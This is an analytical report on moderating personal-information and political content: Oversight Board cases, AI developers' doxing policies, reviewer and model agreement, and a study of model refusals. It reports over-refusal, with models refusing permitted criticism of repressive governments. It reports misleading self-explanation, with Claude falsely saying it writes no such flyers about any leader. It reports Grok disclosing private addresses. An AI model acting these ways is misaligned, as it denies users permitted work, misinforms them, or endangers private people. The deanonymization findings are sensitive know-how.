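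Three users had reported the video, but Meta's systems scored it as low in severity and unlikely to go viral, so no human reviewed it. Meta then automatically closed an appeal under a policy from the COVID-19 pandemic that limited how many reports reached reviewers. The video came down only after the Board brought the case to Meta's attention.

Even if a frontline reviewer had seen the post, they could not have enforced the rule on prisoners of war, because Meta reserved it for specialist teams. This restriction makes sense because telling a prisoner of war from a criminal suspect may require knowledge of the conflict. But specialists then had to learn of a post in some other way, such as from press coverage or an organisation that Meta trusts to report problems. The Board recommended a specialist team to search for such posts during conflicts.

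### A documentary about murdered children

In January 2022, the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America Urdu posted an 11-minute documentary about Javed Iqbal, who sexually abused and murdered about 100 children in Pakistan in the 1990s. The documentary included newspaper clippings with victims' names and faces. Meta prohibits content that identifies alleged child victims of sexual exploitation, with no exception for news reporting. Under its internal definition, a real name or a visible face is enough to identify a victim.

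In the Oversight Board's *News Documentary on Child Abuse in Pakistan*, reviewers still misjudged the video for a year and a half. Sixty-seven users reported it, and both automated and human reviews concluded that it broke no rule. A system that looks for posts likely to go viral flagged it eight times. In August 2023, after about 21.8 million views, Meta's policy team removed it and refused a newsworthiness allowance. Meta said the risk of harm outweighed the public interest but did not specify the harm. It gave the broadcaster no strike, partly because it had taken so long to act.

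In May 2024, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to restore the documentary. The majority gave most weight to the passage of time. The crimes had happened about 25 years earlier and none of the victims had survived, so naming them could do them little direct harm. Child abuse remained common and underreported in Pakistan, where the authorities restrict the press, and the film did not sensationalize the subject.

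The minority replied that the children's dignity and their families' privacy do not expire, and that the broadcaster could have told the same story without names and faces. The history of the case gives some support to both sides. In 1999 a Pakistani newspaper published the names and photographs of 57 alleged victims, which alerted their families and caused a public outcry after the authorities had failed to investigate seriously. Identifying the children served an urgent purpose then that it no longer served by 2022, although by that time it was also less likely to cause harm.

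The majority accepted that the faces could have been blurred but thought removing the whole documentary was disproportionate. The Board noted that the broadcaster could easily have edited and reposted the film if Meta had explained the violation in more detail. It suggested that Meta offer face-blurring tools and repeated its earlier proposal to let authors edit such posts before Meta permanently removes them.

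The Board kept its general position on naming children after the ruling. It later recommended allowing footage of non-sexual child abuse when people share it to condemn or report the abuse, but only if viewers could not identify the child by name, face or contextual clues. Meta responded to this recommendation in September 2025.

The Pakistani case also shows why errors are hard to count. The reviewers who left the documentary up reached the same outcome as the Board, but only because they had missed a clear violation. An audit against the written rule would count their decision as a false negative, while an audit against the Board's final decision would find no error.

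### Live locations on Twitter

On 14 December 2022, Twitter, now X, suspended @ElonJet, an account that used public flight data to post the movements of Elon Musk's private jet. A student, Jack Sweeney, ran the account, and Musk had bought Twitter that October. The same day, Twitter introduced a rule against sharing another person's live location, even if the information was already public. The next day it suspended several journalists, including reporters from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and CNN. Musk accused them of posting his location in real time. Several had reported on the tracking account or linked to it. Twitter restored most of the journalists' accounts within days, after Musk held polls on reinstating them.

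The new rule allowed people to share locations after a delay, and Sweeney opened another account that posted the flights a day late. A delay is a sensible criterion because it removes much of the danger that someone will intercept the traveller, while still letting journalists report where a powerful person has been. It is also easy to apply, because a reviewer can compare the time of the post with the time of the flight.

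The journalists' suspensions depended instead on whether linking to a tracker, or reporting on it, counts as sharing a location. Musk owned the company and was the person the rule protected. Twitter had no equivalent of the Oversight Board to review the suspensions.

### What frontline reviewers could have known

A fact can decide a case only if someone who knows it also has the authority to act on it. The table lists the most important fact in each dispute and whether frontline reviewers or classifiers could have found it.

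| Post | Result | Deciding fact | Could frontline enforcement have known it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torn Russian passport | Stayed up | The owner destroyed it in front of the press | Probably only by checking news reports about the event |
| Armenian prisoners | Stayed up with a warning screen | Similar videos were helping to expose abuse in this war | No. It took monitoring of the conflict and of other platforms |
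| Captive in Sudan | Removed | The post exposed a prisoner and spread his captors' message | Yes, if an Arabic speaker had reviewed it, but specialists alone could enforce the prisoner rule |
| Pakistani documentary | Restored | The crimes were decades old and no victim had survived | Yes, if an Urdu speaker had watched it, but only specialists could grant an allowance |
| Journalists' posts about @ElonJet | Accounts suspended, most soon restored | Whether a link to a tracker counts as sharing a location | The link was visible, but the rule's meaning was in dispute |

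Classifiers did worse than this suggests, because in these cases they mostly scored how far a post might spread and how harmful it looked. Those scores reflect almost nothing about consent, purpose or how long ago a crime happened.

Meta has said its reviewers can recognise newsworthy posts and escalate them. But none of the posts in the three cases that involved a newsworthiness allowance reached the specialists because a frontline reviewer had spotted its importance. The passport photograph reached them through cross-check, and the Pakistani documentary through a system that predicts which posts will go viral. Meta's security team found the Armenian video after seeing the same footage on Twitter. Three cases can't establish how often reviewers escalate such posts, especially since Meta chose to refer all three. But they suggest that whether an important post from an obscure author reaches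 the specialists can depend on luck.

Unlike Meta's reviewers, an AI model can ask the user for missing context before it answers. It usually can't check the reply, but many tasks don't require that context. The model could translate an article about the torn passport or summarise the Pakistani case without repeating a passport number or a child's name, which is close to what the minority of the Board wanted from the journalists.

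## How AI usage policies handle doxing and personal information

The large AI developers all prohibit using their products to invade people's privacy, but they define violations differently. Depending on the company, the test is the user's purpose, whether the person concerned agreed, or what privacy law allows. If a tenant asks a chatbot for a landlord's home address and the daily movements of the landlord's family, the company's test determines how much it has to find out about the tenant before it can act.

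### Purpose, consent and the law

Anthropic defines doxing by its purpose. Its current policy prohibits using Claude to identify, unmask or locate people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity, or to compile dossiers on them, "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". The policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. The June 2024 version had no such clause, but it prohibited harassment, misusing private information and tracking people's location, which implicitly ruled out most doxing.

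The neighbouring clause on tracking bars users, whatever their purpose, from monitoring a person's location, movements, online activities or associations without consent, even by analysing data already collected. Anthropic's clause on selling profiles is much narrower. It covers people who combine personal data from several sources and sell the result without the subjects' knowledge and agreement, but only when they do so "in furtherance of" a use the policy already prohibits. On a strict reading, that clause does not stop a company from building an ordinary marketing database.

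OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, make authorisation the main test. Users may not "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" other people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. This covers the tenant's request for the family's movements, whatever the tenant's motive. But the policies do not mention doxing or define "private", so a user cannot tell whether the rule covers an address in a public register.

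Consent also matters in Microsoft's code for business customers, whose April 2025 version prohibits persistently tracking anyone through their personal data without valid consent. The consumer terms for its Copilot chatbot, which took effect that October, list doxing as an example of sharing private information (Microsoft, 2025). They also prohibit collecting other people's sensitive personal data or inferring traits such as religion, political opinions and sexual orientation.

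Other rules on personal information depend on privacy law. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits collecting, disclosing or inferring private or sensitive information about people unless the user has obtained the right to do so under applicable law. Meta's similar clause for Llama 3 required users to have any "rights and consents" required by law. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) lists using personal data "without legally-required consent" as an example of a prohibited use, but it also prohibits tracking people without their consent, even where the law doesn't require it.

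A developer that uses a legal test does not have to define privacy itself, but the test is hard to apply to a chat. Republishing an address from a property register may be lawful in one country and unlawful in another. EU data protection law does not apply to purely personal or household activity, so it may not cover someone who privately collects details about an ex-partner. Stalking laws may apply, but often only once the person has used the information.

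The company behind Grok, which now publishes its policies as SpaceXSI, has the shortest rule. SpaceXSI (2026) prohibits "stalking, doxing, or phishing" without defining them. In January 2025, when the company still called itself xAI, its policy listed doxing as an example of illegal activity, so it was unclear whether the rule covered lawful doxing. The version of 14 August 2026 does cover it, because it prohibits "illegal, harmful, or abusive activities". Users still can't tell whether asking for one person's address, without publishing it, counts as doxing.

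Google's policy on personal information has become less specific. A September 2024 copy of its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* prohibited generating personally identifying information "for distribution or other harms". The December 2024 version has no such clause. In the blog post *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google told users that it was neither adding policies nor changing how it enforced them. If so, Google still enforces the old rule, but users now have to infer it from broader clauses on privacy, tracking and harassment. Meta's published policy similarly stopped matching its internal rules when it changed its reviewers' instructions on home addresses but left the old sentence about public information in the policy.

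The table gives each developer's main rule for the public or, for Meta, for people who use its downloadable Llama 4 model.

| Developer | Version | Names doxing? | What makes it a violation | Exception for journalism or public benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Yes | Harmful purpose for dossiers and unmasking, lack of consent for tracking | Journalism, with conditions |
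| OpenAI | November 2026 | No | Lack of authorisation | None in general, but approved partners can get exceptions |
| Google | December 2024 | No | Lack of legally required consent, or of any consent for tracking | Possible where public benefit outweighs harm |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | October 2025 | Yes | Violating someone's privacy, for example by sharing private information | None |
| SpaceXSI | August 2026 | Yes | Not defined | None |
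| Meta (Llama 4) | 2025 | Not in its privacy clause | Lack of a legal right to the information | None in its privacy clause |

Meta cannot see what people ask Llama when they run it on their own computers. It has more control over the models it offers through its own servers. Under terms updated on 5 August 2026, which ConductAtlas recorded, customers of that service must follow a separate acceptable-use policy, and Meta may keep their content to detect violations.

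None of the developers explains in its policy what evidence of purpose or consent it looks for. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, had already reported in 2024 that ten leading developers all disclosed which uses they prohibited but gave little information about how they put those rules into practice.

### Exceptions for journalists

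Reporters often need to do what these rules restrict, such as compiling information about people who don't want it compiled. Anthropic exempts journalism from its surveillance rules "provided these activities are not used for the purposes prohibited above". That condition sensibly excludes someone who claims to be a reporter and gives an address to a mob. It is less clear how it applies to real reporting. A story about an official who took bribes harms the official, and a reporter investigating a minister's travel has to monitor the minister's movements without consent. Anthropic presumably means wrongful harm and abusive surveillance, but a cautious reporter couldn't rely on the exemption unless the policy said so.

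Google has a broader exception, under which it may allow otherwise prohibited uses for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. The exception is similar to Meta's newsworthiness allowance and may have the same weakness, because Google does not explain in the policy how a user could ask for an exception or who would decide.

OpenAI grants exceptions to specific partners after considering who they are, what they plan to do and what safeguards they have. A large newsroom might negotiate one, but a freelance reporter with an ordinary account probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic also make separate arrangements for governments.

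Journalists may need these exceptions less often with an AI system than on a social network. A reporter can get help understanding a set of company accounts without publishing anyone's details, and much of the information in those accounts isn't private. The exceptions matter most when a reporter is trying to identify someone who is hiding.

### Rules about content and rules about purpose

A content rule, such as Meta's ban on posting private home addresses, prohibits sharing certain information whatever the reason. Anthropic's ban on harmful dossiers is a purpose rule, which prohibits using information of any kind for a certain end.

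To apply a content rule, a reviewer or classifier has to recognise whether an address belongs to a home or a dental surgery, and whether the resident is a private person or a president in an official residence. Someone can usually check these facts. The rule fails when the information is harmless in context, as when a user asks a chatbot to format addresses for wedding invitations. It also fails when the harm comes from information the rule doesn't list. For example, a tenant who knows when the landlord leaves the gym and collects the children from school can frighten the family without knowing their home address.

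A purpose rule handles both of those cases better, because it allows the wedding invitations and covers the school run. But it depends on knowing why the user wants the information, and often the only evidence is what the user chose to type. The rule therefore works best against people who are open about their plans. A stalker can leave out the reason or invent a good one. A classifier may also wrongly flag an angry tenant who writes that they want to ruin their landlord and then asks how to file a claim for the deposit.

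People who dox someone on Facebook often state their purpose openly because they want readers to join in. Someone who uses a chatbot to find a person's house doesn't need to persuade anyone, so an AI developer that borrows a social media rule that depends on the user's purpose will lack some of the best evidence of that purpose.

Consent is no easier to establish. Meta refused to let people reshare addresses with the resident's permission because a reviewer often can't know whether the resident gave it. An AI developer has even less information, since the person concerned isn't part of the conversation. In practice, the developer has to either assume that nobody consented, which makes the rule work like a content rule, or take the user's word, which lets through almost anyone willing to lie.

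An AI developer can combine the two approaches because it can withhold an answer without punishing the user. A content rule is reasonable for deciding what the model may reveal, since most people who are refused a home address could ask the person or a mutual friend instead. Banning a user should require evidence of a harmful purpose.

### Guidance for the models themselves

Besides usage policies, which tell people what they may do, developers write guidance on how their models should behave and use it in training. In the first version of its guidance, the *Model Spec*, published in May 2024, OpenAI told its models not to provide private or sensitive information about people, even if it was available somewhere online. It kept the rule in the February 2025 version. The models may give information about public figures that is generally known and unlikely to cause harm. For example, OpenAI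 says a model should provide a public official's office phone number but not their personal number.

This is mostly a content rule, and it avoids the mistake Meta made with its exception for "publicly available" addresses. Whether a user has violated OpenAI's usage policy depends on whether they had authorisation, but the model can decline to give a personal phone number without knowing that. A user who asked in good faith may not have broken any rule.

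*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, instead asks Claude to weigh privacy and freedom from undue surveillance against other values, such as access to information. Claude should consider how likely and severe the harm is, whether it is reversible, and whether the conversation shows signs of bad intent. Doxing isn't on the document's short list of things Claude must never do, which includes helping to create biological weapons.

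Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best across the whole group. This makes hidden motives easier to handle, because even though Claude can't determine why a particular tenant wants an address, it can estimate why people in general ask for one and how bad the worst outcome would be.

Another factor in the constitution is how much Claude's help adds to what is freely available. If Claude gave that factor too much weight, it would repeat Meta's mistake with public records. Considering how severe and reversible the harm is should prevent this, but the outcome depends on Claude's judgement each time. OpenAI's rule is more predictable for users, while Anthropic's leaves more room to answer unusual requests that deserve an answer.

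In its code for business customers, Microsoft reserves the right to limit responses to "probing for personal data" even where the code allows the request. Other developers should also say that their models may refuse requests their rules allow, because users may otherwise take a refusal as an accusation.

### What chatbots have revealed

A usage policy that prohibits doxing does not guarantee that a model will refuse to do it. In December 2025, the technology news site Futurism reported that it had asked Grok about 33 people who were not public figures. Grok gave current home addresses for ten and outdated ones for another seven. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests. xAI, which makes Grok, had prohibited doxing in its usage policy since at least January 2025, but the policy was addressed to users.

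The test was small, and Futurism did not choose the names at random, so the result isn't an estimate of how often Grok reveals addresses. xAI has since released newer models. But the contrast with the other chatbots suggests that developers could prevent this behaviour at the time. The out-of-date addresses also matter because someone looking for an enemy at an old address may find a stranger living there.

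Grok mostly had to retrieve information that already appeared beside a person's name. Identifying an anonymous author is a different ability. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, a February 2026 paper by Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, tested whether language models could match pseudonymous Hacker News and Reddit accounts to their owners or to other accounts by the same people. The researchers already knew the correct matches. In the best result, the system found the correct match for 68% of the accounts, and 90% of the matches it proposed were right. The best method without a language model found almost none at the same accuracy.

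Some of the test accounts belonged to people who had publicly linked their own profiles, and the researchers removed those links before the test. These people may reveal more in their posts than someone trying hard to stay hidden, so the system might do worse against a careful whistleblower. But an error rate of one in ten is high if the user plans to act on the answer, because someone trying to punish an anonymous critic could harass the wrong person.

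Models can also infer private facts without identifying anyone. In an earlier study, *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues had language models guess traits such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit posts, and the best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. The output doesn't have to include a name or address, so a filter that looks only for contact details would miss these inferences. On paper, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta cover them with their bans on inferring sensitive traits.

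These studies suggest that Anthropic's specific ban on unmasking people is more useful than a general ban on sharing private information. Someone may identify a pseudonymous author by having a model connect public posts, none of which reveals the author's identity on its own.

### Five requests

A model should give users the address of a senator's office if they ask for it. Senators publish their office addresses so that people can write to them or visit, and none of the developers' rules treats that information as private. The main danger is that a crude filter will block any request combining a politician's name with the word "address". If the user has just described a plan to attack the senator, the rules on violence apply and the model should refuse, even though the address is harmless.

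Usage policies do not clearly settle whether a user may ask for a private person's home address. Anthropic prohibits collecting "non-public contact details" without permission, but a home address may appear in a public record, and the ban on dossiers applies only when there is a harmful purpose. A user who asks for such an address and gives no reason may therefore have broken no rule. Under OpenAI's policy, the answer depends on whether an address in a public record still counts as private. The *Model Spec* is clearer that the model should not reveal private information merely because it is online somewhere. The model should decline and ask what the user is trying to do, and the developer has no reason to record a violation.

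People also ask about their own data. Someone who pastes in a CV and asks for a better layout has already given the model their address, and the model reveals nothing by repeating it. A blanket filter on addresses would protect no one here and would annoy users. The risk is greater when a user gives a name, claims it as their own and asks what can be found online about that person. If the claim were true, the user's consent would settle the matter, but a stalker could make the same claim. The developer could compare the name with the one on the account, although many people share names and some accounts have none. A safer answer would explain how to find and remove personal listings, or name the types of sites that hold them, without compiling the person's details. This would still help most people who want to protect themselves.

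A journalist tracing a company's owner has a good case for getting the model's help under nearly all of these rules. Company registers and court filings exist partly so the public can find out who controls a business. The model can help read them, follow a chain of holding companies and point out where the evidence is weak. It doesn't need to verify that the user is a journalist, because a customer or a competitor could reasonably get the same help. It should leave out the owner's home address and children unless the story depends on them, much as the Oversight Board expected news outlets to do.

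The request becomes difficult if the documents lead only to a pseudonymous account and the journalist asks who is behind it. Anthropic's exemption for journalism might cover this, and Google could decide that the public benefit outweighs the harm. Microsoft's Copilot terms make no exception for journalism, tell users not to try to verify someone's identity, and restrict Copilot to personal use. The model could also identify the wrong person. Helping the journalist check a name they already have against the documents would be less risky than producing a list of suspects.

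In the last request, a user tells an agent, a model that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task over many steps, to collect everything it can find about an ex-partner. Anthropic's tracking clause prohibits monitoring a person's online activities, movements or associations without consent, so the instruction may break the policy even if the user never mentions revenge. Under a rule based only on purpose, the developer would have to know why the user wanted the information. OpenAI's ban on profiling people without authorisation covers the request more plainly, and SpaceXSI could treat it as stalking.

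The developers make users responsible for what their agents do. Anthropic's policy covers the actions an agent takes through browsers and connected systems, and Microsoft tells Copilot users that they are "solely responsible" for such actions. These rules help decide whom to penalise afterwards, but they do not protect the ex-partner while the agent is working. Each step, such as opening a public page, saving a photograph or noting the name of an employer, may look harmless. A filter that checks the steps one at a time might not flag anything until an address appears, when the agent has already assembled most of the profile. The model therefore has to evaluate the whole task before starting it.

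The agent should not assume the worst about the user, however. Some people who ask about an ex-partner have escaped an abusive one and need evidence for a court order. The agent could organize the threatening messages they already have, explain what a court usually asks for and direct them to a domestic violence service, all without searching for where the ex-partner now lives. Abusers and people who fled abuse would get the same help, so the developer would not have to work out which one the user is. If the user then asks the agent to find out when the ex-partner is home alone, the developer has much stronger grounds for acting against the account.

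## Consistency: do reviewers and models reach the same decision?

Enforcing a usage policy often requires judgement. Under Anthropic's rule on dossiers, for example, someone has to decide whether a user who collects information about an ex-partner means to harass them. Two reviewers can apply the same rule to the same conversation and disagree, so whether the user keeps the account can depend on which reviewer got the case.

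Consistency can mean that a reviewer decides the same case the same way in March and in June, that different reviewers decide it the same way, or that a company treats like cases alike when the people involved differ in language, country or group. Decisions can be consistent in one of these senses but not in another. If every reviewer is harsher on posts in Arabic than on similar posts in English, the reviewers can agree perfectly while treating Arabic speakers unfairly.

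### Measuring agreement

Suppose two reviewers look at the same 100 posts. Each allows 90 and removes 10, and they make the same decision on 90 of the posts. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because both reviewers allow nearly everything. If they decided at random at these rates, both would allow a given post 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would remove it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on about 82 posts.

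Cohen's kappa measures how far the reviewers got beyond chance, as a share of how far they could have got:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The score here is low because both reviewers removed only five of the 15 posts that at least one of them removed. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply the same idea to larger groups of reviewers.

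For *HateModerate* (2023), annotators checked whether example sentences matched specific content rules. They agreed on about 90% of the hateful examples and 91% of the harmless ones, but alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.52 for the hateful examples and 0.81 for the harmless ones. These figures imply that chance would have produced about 78% agreement on the hateful examples and 54% on the harmless ones.

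A common guideline treats an alpha of 0.8 as good agreement and 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) applied this guideline to commercial services that tell advertisers which news pages are safe to appear on. Two of the services had an alpha of only 0.42 on 329 articles.

Kappa can also understate reviewers' consistency when violations are rare. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators agreed on more than 97% of decisions about whether a post was a scam, yet kappa averaged 0.25 across languages. Scores from different sets of posts are therefore only roughly comparable, and none measures whether the reviewers were right.

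### How often human moderators agree

Few studies have tried to measure how often working moderators disagree. *Venire* (2024), which proposed a tool to help Reddit moderators find contested cases, found only two in its literature review. On the Polish site Wykop.pl, five trained moderators independently judge each post that users report, and the majority decides. *BAN-PL* (2023) put their average agreement at 0.59.

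Written rules help reviewers agree, but even reviewers who share a language and culture can interpret the same rules differently. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), Arab annotators judged Facebook posts first by the company's Community Standards and then by their own opinion. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.52 with the rules and 0.37 without them.

Agreement also varies by language. When annotators in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* separated violent from non-violent hate speech, their kappa averaged 0.67 across languages but ranged from 0.45 to 0.79. A platform that enforces one global rule may therefore be much more predictable for users in some languages than in others.

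*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million real approvals and removals from the public logs of 24 Reddit communities, instead of asking annotators to label posts. In about one in seven cases, two moderators took opposite actions on the same content, although nearly half of these disputes involved at least one bot. Doxing made up a larger share of the disputed cases than of the undisputed ones. Formatting rules, which need little interpretation, caused few disputes.

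The rate of one in seven could be too low or too high as an estimate for moderation in general. The logs show a dispute only if a second moderator acts, so the rate excludes decisions that a colleague would have opposed but never saw. On the other hand, the communities volunteered to publish their logs, and many of them discuss politics or conspiracy theories, which probably produce more hard cases than topics such as gardening.

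### Models that read the policy

Older moderation classifiers learned a rule from thousands of labelled examples, so a company that changed the rule had to label new examples. Many newer systems take the policy's text as input. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes one in which the prompt contains instructions, the policy and the post, and the model estimates the probability that the post breaks the policy.

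Early results showed poor agreement between models. In *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (2024), language models that scored posts against community rules reached a kappa of only 0.25.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled every post under Bluesky's categories of harm, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.81, and a third settled their disagreements. Some prompts given to the models only defined the categories, while others added the reasons for the rules, or specific instructions with exceptions.

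On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, found 67% of the violations, and 55% of the posts it flagged were real violations. Bluesky's own system of software and human moderators flagged nothing wrongly but found only 12% of the violations. The F1 score, which combines these two rates into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.60 for Gemini 3.5, 0.52 for the open models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, 0.41 for GPT-5.6 and 0.22 for Bluesky's system.

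Only 2.7% of the random posts, about 27, broke a rule, so a few different decisions would have changed these scores noticeably. Gemini's false flags would rule it out for automatic bans, but not for choosing which posts a person should check.

Specific instructions roughly halved the number of posts that the models flagged and brought their decisions closer to the researchers'. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) found a similar benefit when an automated system expanded a short policy into fuller rules. Two small models' average F1 scores rose from 0.75 to 0.79 and from 0.81 to 0.83, with the largest gains in subjective categories such as harassment.

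The drawback is that decisions can depend on how a company words its policy. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that even minor changes in wording can alter a model's decision on the same content. Majumdar and colleagues found that 95% to 96% of a model's decisions stayed the same when they changed the policy's level of detail. But when few posts break a rule, changing one decision in twenty can double or halve the number of flags.

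A developer also can't assume that an existing safety classifier will follow a new policy. Meta trained Llama Guard 4 to detect unsafe chatbot prompts and answers under Meta's own list of harms. It scored 0.14 on the random Bluesky posts, and 0.24 when the researchers gave it Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, the general model it is based on, scored 0.44 with the same policy. Training the classifier on one fixed set of rules seems to have made it worse at applying others.

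### Cases that divide both people and models

The models in the Bluesky study usually agreed with each other. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 scored 0.78 on Gwet's AC1, another statistic that corrects for chance. They agreed more on the other posts. When they disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of the policy. On a crude post, for example, Gemma might cite the definition of rudeness while Qwen cited an exception to it.

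Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in these disagreements, and their own agreement fell to a kappa of 0.27. The researchers could not agree on an answer in many of the cases, so it would be misleading to count each disagreement as one model's mistake.

Alipour and colleagues found the same pattern on Reddit. They gave six language models a comment and the community's rules and asked whether the moderators had finally approved or removed it. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 when no moderators had disagreed and about 0.51 when human moderators had disagreed with each other. The sample was balanced between approvals and removals, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The models did not see the surrounding conversation, which may have settled some of these cases, and stronger models might do better. But accuracy measured mostly on easy cases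 is weak evidence of how a model will handle hard ones, and doxing cases are often hard.

### Using disagreement to find ambiguous rules

If several capable models interpret a rule differently, the rule may be defective. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to look for defects in OpenAI's *Model Spec*.

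Researchers generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two reasonable values. In one, a user preparing for a board meeting asks for a short statement, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the researchers measured disagreement by the spread of the scores. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement.

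The researchers then checked answers from five OpenAI models against the *Model Spec*. All five broke it on 0.7% of the requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed least and 9.7% of those on which they disagreed most. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. For example, the *Model Spec* told models to assume that users have good intentions but also to avoid giving dangerous help. For some requests with both research and harmful uses, a model would break one principle by answering and the other by refusing.

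The three models that judged whether the answers complied also had trouble agreeing, with a kappa of 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48% of the answers, while OpenAI's o3 found them in 36%. In one case, a user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the refusal as compliant because the *Model Spec* lets a model push back when a request goes against the user's interests. Claude rated it as a violation because users may ask a model to transform text they provide.

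The judges' disagreement makes the exact percentages less reliable, but it helps locate unclear passages. An AI developer could run the same kind of test on a draft usage policy. If several models gave different answers on whether an address in a property register is private, the developer could define "private" before any users lost their accounts over it.

### Criticism of repressive governments

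The studies above mostly compare how different reviewers or models judge the same case. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) tested whether the same model treats similar cases alike. It gave ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI the same requests about different governments and compared how often they refused.

The Board chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. It compared them with Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which have no such laws or rarely enforce them. For each place, it named four targets, such as the head of state and the government as a whole. It used seven prompts:

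- Two asked for critical material, namely a protest flyer and a satirical limerick.
- Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, deserved support or should face protests.
- Two asked for a justification of violence against the target or a satirical poem about it.

The Board sent every request five times in March 2026 and received 13,524 usable answers. All the requests were in English and came from an internet address in Australia, so the restrictive laws did not apply to the user. The Board accessed the models directly through cloud services, with the services' extra safety filters turned off. People using the companies' own chatbot apps might have received different answers.

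The models refused 34% of requests for critical material about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the others. The difference appeared only in requests for flyers and limericks. Models refused 41% of the requests for opinions in both groups, and more than 90% of the requests involving violence. Refusal rates also varied widely between models, and the table gives the rates for critical material that the Board reported for eight of them.

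| Model | Places with fewer restrictions | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast never refused. GPT-5.2 refused fairly often but about equally for both groups, which shows that a model can be consistent without being permissive. These results suggest that developers can avoid the gap.

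In five attempts per leader, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always wrote protest flyers about Donald Trump and King Charles III, and always refused to write them about the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince and Xi Jinping. It sometimes explained these refusals by saying that it did not make such material about any political leader. A user who asked only about Xi would have had no reason to doubt this explanation. The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable, so a refusal can also misinform the user about the rules.

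Individual models also responded inconsistently when the same request was repeated. Claude wrote three of five requested flyers about Japan's then prime minister, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote two of five about Xi. The Board used a common setting that adds some randomness to the answers, so a user who is refused can sometimes succeed by sending the same words again.

### What could explain the refusals

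The requests came from Australia, where a flyer against the Thai king is legal. A developer could still argue that the cases differ because someone who hands out the flyer in Bangkok may go to prison, and some of the models' responses did mention safety. But a model could address that risk by writing the flyer and adding a warning. Gemini 3 Pro's response to the Board was instead that it could not produce content that violated laws against insulting the monarchy.

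Local law doesn't fully explain the pattern either. Taiwan has robust protections for free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan's leaders and institutions, compared with 7.5% for the other four places with fewer restrictions. The model may have learned to avoid subjects presented as sensitive in its training data, regardless of local law.

The Oversight Board could not determine what caused the refusals, but suggested that both the training data and developers' later adjustments might contribute. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) calls the refusals censorship, but if that means a deliberate decision to suppress criticism, the test doesn't establish it. It is also not known whether governments asked for the refusals. *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box*, by Board member Asare-Kyei (2026), reports that the Board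 filed freedom of information requests in five countries to find out, and that all five were declined.

The study used only two prompts for critical material and covered only ten places, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive places after adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, with a confidence interval from about 2.8 to 27. Developers have also released newer models since March. Meta funds the Board and makes Llama 4 Maverick, one of the models tested, but the Board says Meta had no role in the research, and the model's result was unfavorable.

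The Associated Press asked several AI companies to respond, but the article by Tang (2026), *Meta Oversight Board study*, contained no replies. It also described a separate study, published in *Nature* in May, in which answers varied with the language of the question. ChatGPT said China was not generally considered a democracy when asked in English, but said the answer depended on the definition of democracy when asked in Chinese. The Board tested only in English, so it would have missed such differences.

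An AI developer could use the Board's method to check its own enforcement by changing one detail in a request and comparing the results. For example, it could ask for a private person's home address and vary only the person's nationality. The hard part is choosing details that shouldn't affect the decision. Doxing is more dangerous for a dissident than for most people, so a model would be right to be more careful with a dissident's address.

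### Detailed rules or room for judgement

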